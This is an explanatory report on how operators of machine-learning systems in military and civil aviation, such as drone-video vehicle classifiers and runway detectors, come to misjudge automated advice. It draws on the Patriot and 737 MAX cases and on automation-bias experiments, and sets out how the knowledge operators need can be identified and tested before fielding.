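# Operator understanding of machine-learning systems in military and aviation use, and how to assess it before fielding

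## Why operating a learned system differs from operating ordinary automation

In a machine-learning (ML) system, developers derive the behaviour of at least one component from training data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Armed forces and civil aviation have begun to give such systems to operators, the people who use a system on the job, such as intelligence analysts, weapon crews, pilots and air traffic controllers. An operator has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to act on the system's output. Judging this well requires knowing when the output tends to be right, which is harder for operators to find out for a learned system than for the automation they already use.

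The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the software that grew out of it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, lists automated defensive weapons, electronic warfare, vehicle navigation and speech-to-text among current uses of ML. Military staffs are also trying out language models. Civil aviation has moved more slowly. In 2020 an Airbus test aircraft took off and landed using image recognition, but in 2025 developers of camera-based aids for pilots were still working towards approval. In Britain, the air traffic service NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have been testing ML controllers in simulated airspace.

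### A vehicle classifier and a runway detector

A hypothetical but typical example is a vehicle classifier for drone video. A drone circles over a road and sends video to a ground station. The software draws a box around each vehicle and attaches one of five labels (armoured vehicle, military truck, civilian truck, bus, car) with a confidence score between 0 and 100%. An analyst watches the screen and recommends that a commander ignore the vehicle, keep the drone on it, ask for a second sensor, or treat it as a possible target. The analyst can disagree with the label because they also see the video, but the commander may have only the recommendation.

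A civil counterpart is software that uses a camera on an aircraft's nose to mark the runway or nearby traffic on the pilot's display. The pilot decides whether to continue the approach or turn away. The stakes and the time available differ from the analyst's, but this software also learned its behaviour from data.

### How a supervised model learns

In supervised learning, people first collect images and label each one with the correct answer. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the pixels of an image into a score for every possible label. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, and unlike the coefficients of an ordinary statistical regression, these generally have no clear meaning to an engineer.

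Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the labels. A common measure of misfit is

J(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, n for the number of training images, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label, and p for the score (as a fraction of 1) that the model gives to that label. If an image shows an armoured vehicle and the model gives that label 0.70, the image adds −ln 0.70, about 0.36, to the sum. At a score of 0.10 it adds about 2.30. A training program works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower J, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then usually fix the parameters and check the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training set. At no point does anyone write down what an armoured vehicle looks like.

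Machine learning handles tasks for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. On ImageNet, a public benchmark in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, an answer counts as an error only if the right class is missing from the model's five best guesses. A learned model called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up. In 2015 another learned model reached 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for people. These figures come from *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter in a National Academies study of AI testing written for the US Air Force. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training images, which made the task easier than it would be in wartime or winter conditions.

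### Why the errors are hard to foresee

The sum J includes only the training images, so training does not directly constrain the output for other kinds of image. That output depends on how the fitted formula happens to extend to them. The committee therefore asked that training data be complete, meaning that they cover all the inputs that can occur in use, and considered this much harder to achieve than ensuring that each sample is valid. Real conditions vary too much, and rare events leave little data. The committee's companion chapter, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), where DAF is the Department of the Air Force, calls it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. In its example, a model mislabels an object because the training images contained no such object, and a targeting decision is then based on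 the wrong label.

The vehicle classifier would readily make that error. In the usual design its five scores must add up to 100%, so a vehicle type missing from the training set still gets one of the five labels. A crane truck may be labelled "armoured vehicle, 92%". Unintended regularities in the training images can cause similar problems. If most armoured vehicles in those images stood on dirt tracks and most buses on asphalt, the road surface helps to lower J just as the shape of the hull does. A bus on a dirt track then becomes a risky case that no manual would list.

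Engineers call a change between training conditions and conditions of use a domain shift. An average can hide its effect, as some invented figures show. Suppose the classifier labels 96% of vehicles correctly on clear ground and 60% in snow, and that 5% of the test images contain snow. The test report gives an accuracy of 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60, or about 94%. In a winter deployment where half the images contain snow, the unchanged model gets 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 60, or 78%. An analyst who knows only the 94% figure has a number that is slightly too low for clear ground and far too high for snow.

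Brittleness is harder to deal with than snow, which an analyst can at least recognise. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes it as a problem in which very small changes in the input produce sharply different outputs. The label on the analyst's screen might flip from "civilian truck" to "armoured vehicle" between two frames that look identical to a person. Testers may be unable to reproduce such an error because they cannot recreate the exact pixels. The guidebook adds that the limits of acceptable performance may turn up intermittently throughout the tested conditions rather than at their edges.

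This makes it unsafe to test a system under a few conditions and estimate its performance between them, as testers routinely do. Suppose testers measure 95% accuracy from a height of 1,000 metres and 91% from 3,000. If they were measuring the resolution of a camera lens, they could estimate the value at 2,000 metres with some confidence, since the laws of optics describe how resolution falls with distance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of its developmental-test office, attributes the difficulty with ML to the lack of an underlying theory that would support such interpolation. At 2,000 metres the vehicles might appear at a pixel size that was rare in the training set, and accuracy might dip there and recover at greater heights.

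Both documents are guidance and report few measurements, and their claims are about "some" or "many" models, so they do not establish how brittle any particular classifier is. Testers have to find that out case by case, by searching for inputs that cause errors and, for some models, by using mathematical methods that bound the worst error. The results then have to reach the analyst in a form short enough to remember, and the guidebook lists this among the new difficulties.

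### What a rule-based autopilot makes possible

An airliner's autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. In altitude-hold mode, the software compares the altitude the pilot selected with the altitude the instruments measure and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Heading mode does the same for direction. A manual can list every mode, the conditions for entering and leaving it, and what the display shows while it is active. An instructor can take a pilot through every mode in a simulator.

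Operators can also be taught the aircraft's limits. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of an envelope stated as ranges of altitude and cruising speed, plus the permissible weather. Inside it, behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know the exceptions. Performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. No theory supplies equivalent numbers for a classifier. Testers map its operating envelope (the conditions in which tests have shown it to perform acceptably) by trial, and the map has gaps.

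Faults in conventional equipment also tend to be visible to the operator. According to the National Academies committee, decades of testing and flying gave US aircrews a broad understanding of how their hardware and software could fail, which indication would appear and what to do next. When a learned system gives a wrong label, no part has broken, the program is running as its developers built it, and the screen looks the same as it does when the label is right.

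Rule-based automation also surprises people, and the committee cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a case of poor human-system design. The flight-control software in those accidents followed explicit rules. It pushed the nose down based on the reading of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. But Boeing could explain the information pilots lacked in a few paragraphs once it chose to, whereas there may be no one who could have written such an explanation for the bus on the dirt track.

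The operator's difficulty comes from the technique a system uses, not from how much the system does by itself. A rule-based autopilot flies the aircraft for hours, while the vehicle classifier, whose behaviour is learned, only puts words on a screen. The guidebook separates autonomy, which concerns the tasks people delegate, from the technique that carries them out. The difficulty returns with each new version because developers who retrain a model on new data may change where it is weak. An analyst's working idea of the classifier, which psychologists call a mental model, can therefore go out of date overnight.

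### Human systems integration

If a manual cannot contain everything operators need to know, the rest has to come from the display, the training, the choice of people and the way they divide the work. Human systems integration (HSI) is the engineering discipline that deals with these together, fitting a system to the people who use, maintain and support it. According to SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, most projects once centred on the technology and left human considerations to training, and the resulting systems were hard to use and needed a lot of staff. The US Army was among the first to respond, with its MANPRINT programme in 1986.

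The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page names seven domains (the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). Applied to the vehicle classifier, they raise questions like these:

- human factors engineering: can the analyst read box, label and score at a glance, and still see the vehicle underneath?
- manpower: how many analysts does each video feed need?
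- personnel: must the analyst already be able to tell vehicle types apart without help?
- training: what practice does the analyst get with the classifier's errors, as well as with its buttons?
- safety and occupational health: what does a long shift at the screen do to the analyst, and whom could a wrong label injure?
- force protection and survivability: can the crew of the ground station survive an attack and carry on?
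- habitability: are light, noise, temperature and rest good enough for sustained work?

The Air Force's *HSI Domains* defines manpower as the number of people and personnel as the aptitudes, skills and experience they bring. The domains trade off against one another. If a command uses the classifier to replace three analysts with one, it saves manpower, but the remaining analyst has less time to check each label. The display and the training then have to make up for the lost time, if they can. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well its systems performed on HSI.

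### Two kinds of test, and who decides

Before a system is fielded, or put into operational use, it goes through two kinds of test. Developmental tests serve to find faults and guide design while the system is being developed. Operational tests assess whether the system works for its mission when representative users operate it in realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that contractors and the government both conduct developmental tests, but only the government conducts operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the governing instruction, calls for "typical military users".

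For the vehicle classifier, a developmental test might run 10,000 labelled images through the software and count the errors. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use it on a live feed at night, with a commander waiting, and count their bad recommendations. The classifier could do well in the first test and badly in the second if analysts accept its errors or ignore it.

Traditionally the Air Force ran developmental and operational testing in sequence and sent a system back to developmental testing if it failed the operational test. The National Academies committee concluded that this arrangement, which had served for about 70 years, does not work for AI software because the software needs continual retraining and retesting. The sequence can also be bypassed when AI is added to a larger system already in service, outside the usual acquisition process, as happened with the few Air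 Force examples the committee knew of, including Maven.

Under the 2024 instruction, fielding is an acquisition decision; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors tests, reports on them independently and advises the Secretary of Defense, but does not make that decision. It now lies increasingly with portfolio acquisition executives, who each head a group of related programmes. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement of November 2025 that each of these executives would be the "single accountable official". The Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) delegates decision authority to them from 4 July 2026, except for certain major and special-interest programmes. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported a similar shift in the Army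 that month.

Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the executives who weigh worrying test results are also responsible for delivering on time and under budget. GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the independent operational-test office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law does not require. The November reform also called for less test oversight, though GAO did not assess the effects of the November changes. The law still requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes.

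Civil aviation separates the roles more sharply, because the public authority that approves a product does not buy it. A manufacturer that wants to sell the runway detector applies for approval to the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU, and has to show that the equipment meets the authority's requirements. Those requirements were developed around systems whose behaviour engineers could write down.

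## How operators misjudge automated advice: accidents and experiments

Operators also misjudge rule-based systems, even when engineers could have explained exactly what the software would do. Investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting accidents, and psychologists have studied similar mistakes in experiments. Researchers use "reliance" to mean the behaviour of acting on a system's output, and "trust" to mean an attitude towards the system. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. For example, an analyst over-relies by reporting a crane truck as an armoured vehicle because the classifier labelled it as one, and under-relies by dismissing the same label on a real armoured vehicle.

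Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert.

The two accident cases below, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did not involve machine learning. They are useful because official investigators established much of what the operators saw and did. Accounts of ML systems in recent wars are less settled. Early reports on Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think that is probably wrong. They also cite press reports that US forces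 used the Maven system extensively in the war against Iran, but such reports do not establish how operators dealt with its errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, its software classifies each track by flight path and other characteristics, and a small crew supervises from a van. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but in the other two the units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the human-factors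 assessment that the Army requested after the shootdowns.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track with IFF, an identification system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

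The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes found by the Royal Air Force inquiry. The missile criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other air traffic and had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

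Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds, whereas the British figure is a minute. The difference matters because a check is possible in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The British figure is probably better because it comes from the inquiry into this particular flight.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and neglected how to recognise false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an Army briefing, that for twelve years the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened. Hawley adds that units practised fixed drills and judged crews by how well they performed them. Crews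 could therefore believe they were ready for combat without ever having to question a classification. He quotes the Army's board of inquiry, whose report is classified, as finding the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Crews also believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although a series of operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks. By Hawley's account, developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the known errors, but no test checked whether they could.

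The second shootdown happened despite a precaution that commanders had introduced after the first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire before someone had taken a second look. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries below were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The director either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot it under pressure. This was a wrong mental model of the system's modes, which is a different failure from believing a wrong label.

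The Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who in its view had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral judge. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also criticised the largely automatic way of operating and the training that taught operators to trust the software. It listed these problems alongside the poor performance of IFF and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. Automation bias is thus one cause among several, and in the Tornado case the crew had little independent evidence to weigh against the screen.

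The Defense Science Board also pointed to the ratio of friendly to hostile objects, which was over 4,000 to 1, with some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements. At that ratio, even very accurate software produces alarms that deserve suspicion. If it mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would be right about 99.98% of friendly flights, yet over the campaign it would raise about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones. When a crew saw the missile symbol, the chance that it marked a real missile would be only slightly better than even.

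Delay can also do harm. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this put Patriot out of action. If Iraq had fired more missiles, the coalition might have suffered from under-reliance on the system, which in this case a headquarters had imposed.

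The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and showed them how to query its classifications. Even so, during a test of new software in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues saw simulated friendly-fire incidents too often. The test unit's training had followed its schedule, but crews had not reached the required performance. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

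### The 737 MAX and an untested assumption about pilots

MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in the 737 MAX crashes, moved the horizontal tail surface when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again after five seconds. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. The case is relevant to how a manufacturer predicts what operators will do when automation fails, rather than to excessive trust, since the pilots were fighting the software.

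Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate without cause. It rated this hazard "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigation board, traces the rating to assumptions about pilots that federal guidance permitted. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

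Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It made the tail surface move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake, which is the warning for a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude instruments disagreed. The airline crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most, rather than respond to one clear symptom as the simulator pilots had.

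Three crews faced the fault and responded differently. On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the crew countered several nose-down inputs, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and landed safely. On the accident flight, a different crew countered more than twenty inputs over six minutes but did not fully offset the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose still pulled down hard. The recorded data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the impact, and another automatic input followed.

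None of these responses matched the assumptions, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts affect pilots. The board worked from preliminary accident reports, so its account of each flight is provisional, but the gap in the simulator tests does not depend on those details. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration to develop methods for checking such assumptions and require them in certification. In 2002, a joint study by the agency and industry had already described the existing ways of assessing human error as unsatisfactory.

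In both cases the design relied on people to catch a known kind of failure, but nobody had tested whether they would catch it in the form in which they would encounter it. A developer who argues that analysts will notice the vehicle classifier's wrong labels makes a similar assumption. Showing an analyst one wrong label in a quiet room would not properly test that assumption if the real job involves watching several video feeds while a commander waits for an answer.

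### An identification task in nine countries

Accidents cannot show how common a mistake is or what makes it more likely, because nobody counts the times when operators handled similar advice correctly. In an experiment, researchers can assign right and wrong advice at random and compare the responses.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, or of urban adults in Russia and China. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were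 hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. Three things varied at random: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the instructions described it as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and whether its advice was right. This gave eight conditions, and in a ninth participants received no advice. Switching from a right to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice counts as automation bias.

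Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would not rise steadily with knowledge of it, and their results supported the prediction. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The proposed explanation is that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected people's responses.

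The evidence for the upper end of this curve is weaker than the sample size suggests. The background score combined factual knowledge with familiarity and experience, and Kahn and colleagues later reported that only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the knowledge questions correctly. High and low scorers therefore differed mostly in what they said about themselves, such as whether they had read about AI or done some programming. The experiment does not show that a short course on AI makes operators worse, because it compared people who already differed and did not train them.

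### Decisions to kill, and the record across many tasks

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants made simulated decisions about whether to kill. They had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

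Someone who is unsure may reasonably defer to a second opinion if it is better than chance. The advice in these experiments was not, and the participants had no good way to find that out. The experiments therefore show the harm that results when people do not know how reliable their adviser is, but not how the same people would have treated an adviser whose record they knew.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, asked whether people and AI together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. To compare different tasks they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

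g = (mean score of the combination − mean score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination typically scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the two. Losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content did significantly better. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI helped. If the AI was better, adding people made the result worse.

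An invented example with the vehicle classifier shows how this can happen. The classifier labels 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone would label 800 correctly. When the analyst reviews the classifier's labels, he corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones but also replaces 45 of the 900 right ones with wrong ones. Together they get 900 + 30 − 45 = 885 right, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the classifier alone. Over-reliance leaves 70 errors in place, and under-reliance adds 45. If the analyst simply accepted more labels, he would overturn fewer right ones but also correct fewer wrong ones. For the pair to beat the classifier, the analyst has to get better at distinguishing right labels from wrong ones.

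The meta-analysis does not settle whether an armed force should remove the analyst. Its average covers very different tasks, and most of the scores treat all errors alike, although mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle may be far worse than the reverse. An armed force may also want a person to make the decision for reasons of law and responsibility. But the finding is evidence against the common assumption that adding a human check to a good classifier must improve its accuracy. Combinations lost accuracy on average when the machine alone was more accurate than the person, and this situation becomes more common as classifiers overtake analysts.

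### Lay participants and trained crews

Most of this evidence comes from people whose jobs do not involve identifying targets. Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would perform such a task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The later study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to expect a difference. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

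The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was correct in roughly half of the easier rounds, so these rates understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap.

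Average trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed most of this difference in behaviour. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing tests, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to test history is sensible, but it could not improve accuracy in this experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

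The figures on under-reliance are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that this was far more common than following wrong advice. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it includes too many rounds for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect 1,560 rounds (702 × 5 × 4/9) with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the first answer. A participant who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The percentages therefore cannot be read as the share of useful advice that people refused, and they do not show whether cadets under-rely less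 than other people.

One accident suggests that trained crews can rely far too little on automation. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. An operator who has learned only to be suspicious of automation would be poorly prepared for such a situation.

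The comparison supports the view that trained people are better at resisting wrong advice, but it does not show which part of their training helps. Cadets take courses in military decision-making and learn about AI. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. People who can do a task have more reason to stand by their own judgement. The difference remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years after the public. They were mostly men, all from one American institution, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

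Cadets are not serving operators either, and there is less evidence on people who do the job. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation failed or gave false indications. The pilots made errors of both omission and commission, so experience evidently did not remove the bias. Those who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

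Experiments with lay participants are good evidence that wrong advice can change people's answers, and random assignment allows fair comparisons between kinds of adviser. However, a test team could not apply the error rates from these experiments to a trained crew. Skill and practice should lower the crew's rate, but other features of real work could raise it, so the direction of the difference is unclear. Participants in the identification task received wrong advice about half the time, whereas a fielded system may be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) which found that people commit more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A twelve-minute survey also cannot reproduce the Patriot crew's job, which the general who asked for Hawley's assessment described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom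 followed by one minute of panic.

The content of the training also matters. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors reflect the organisation's decision, not individual bias. The RAF inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. They had followed their procedures, but their training had not prepared them to identify a false alarm.

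## What an operator must know about a machine-learning system

In the Patriot and 737 MAX cases, engineers or testers knew about the weakness in advance, but crews had not learned how it would appear to them during operation. With a machine-learning system, nobody has a complete account of the weaknesses to pass on. The development team has to decide which facts operators need, find out whether anyone knows them, and write them down in a form that operators can later be tested on. An assessor can test whether an operator "picks out the clips in which snow makes the label unreliable", but "understands the classifier's limitations" is too vague to test.

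Together these facts should give the operator a usable mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, defines mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. An analyst must be able to predict the classifier's errors but can do without explaining most of them, since few engineers could say why it mistook a particular bus. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) narrow the idea to when the system errs. They call the division between inputs a model gets right and inputs it gets wrong its error boundary, and treat the operator's mental model as a guess at where that boundary lies. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), earlier studies tended to find that teams performed better when people judged the AI's abilities more accurately.

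### Deriving the list from the division of work

The team starts from the function allocation, which explicitly assigns each task, and responsibility for it, to the human or the machine. In the drone example, the software finds and labels vehicles. The analyst checks the labels, searches for vehicles the software missed and makes a recommendation, and the commander decides. A phrase like "the analyst monitors the system" is too vague because it doesn't make clear whether the analyst has to look for vehicles that have no box.

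Next, the team goes through the job and marks each point where the operator accepts, rejects or overrides an output, or hands over a task. The analyst accepts a label by building a recommendation on it, rejects it by relying on their own view of the vehicle, and overrides it by changing it in the system, where others will see the change. Asking for a second sensor is a handover, and so is taking back the whole search when the software performs badly. An analyst who moves on from a stretch of road where the software has drawn no boxes has also accepted an output. Errors of omission happen at these points, which nothing on the screen marks.

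For each point, the team asks what the operator must predict from the information available at that moment. Suppose the screen shows "armoured vehicle, 92%" on a snowy road, and the analyst must choose between reporting a possible target and asking for a second sensor. The choice depends on how often such labels are right in snow and on this road, what 92% means, and how long the second sensor would take. The team then asks developers and testers for those facts. If nobody has them, the team either runs a test to get them or forbids the use that depends on them.

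A commander needs to know less, but should know how analysts normally use the labels. If analysts mostly pass the labels on, their recommendation gives a commander who has already seen the label little independent evidence.

The list can also show that work is wrongly divided between the analyst and the software. A team that writes the list early can still move tasks from one to the other. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls for developmental tests of human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming to inform the concept of employment, which describes how a unit will use the system. One reason it gives is to avoid costly rework.

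### Features, operating envelope and typical errors

An analyst must first know what the model responds to. Testers can investigate this by changing one thing in an image, such as the road surface, and watching the scores. The analyst doesn't need the full results, only the cases where the model relies on something a person would ignore, because there a person's sense of which images are easy is a poor guide. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. For example, two buses may look the same to an analyst, but the model scores them differently because one is on a track, so its errors seem random to the analyst. The mismatch can also help, because people often have information the model lacks. An analyst who has read that an evacuation convoy is due has evidence about the buses that isn't in the image.

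Second, the operator must know where the system's operating envelope ends, which is called boundary awareness. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) uses the example of a threat warner that works poorly over forest. This is a good way to state a limit because a crew can see forest below the aircraft. "Low contrast between object and background" would be more general but harder to apply in flight. To know what to do, the crew must also know how the warner fails. If it misses threats over forest, the lack of a warning there means little, and the crew should keep a closer lookout or choose another route. If it gives false alarms, the crew has more reason to check a warning before manoeuvring.

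So the third item is which errors occur in which conditions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", which say how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases. A test programme may turn up dozens of subgroups, far more than anyone will remember during a shift. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, offer two measures for choosing among them:

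coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

In the earlier snow example, 50 of 1,000 test images contain snow. The classifier gets 20 of these wrong and 30 right, and it gets 38 of the other 950 wrong. Snow therefore has a coverage of 20/58, or 34%, and an error ratio of 20/30, or 0.67. Clear ground has an error ratio of 38/912, or about 0.04. Stringham and colleagues treated groups with a ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching, but noted that high-stakes uses may call for a lower threshold. Coverage also depends on where the unit is going. If half the images there contain snow, snow accounts for 200 of every 220 errors, so an analyst who remembers only that condition knows where about nine-tenths of the errors occur.

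### Forced guesses and unfamiliar vehicles

The CDAO's other example is a classifier that labels a school bus because it is designed to always give a best guess. An operator who doesn't know this will take the label to mean that the software recognised something, when it may mean only that the other labels fitted even less well.

Developers can set a classifier to output "unknown" when its highest score falls below a threshold. The operator then needs to know that this option exists and roughly how often the software uses it, because a classifier that labels about a third of vehicles "unknown" leaves the analyst with much more work than one that rarely does. The operator also needs to know what a missing label means. The software may have found no vehicle, it may have found one and been unsure, or the video link may have frozen.

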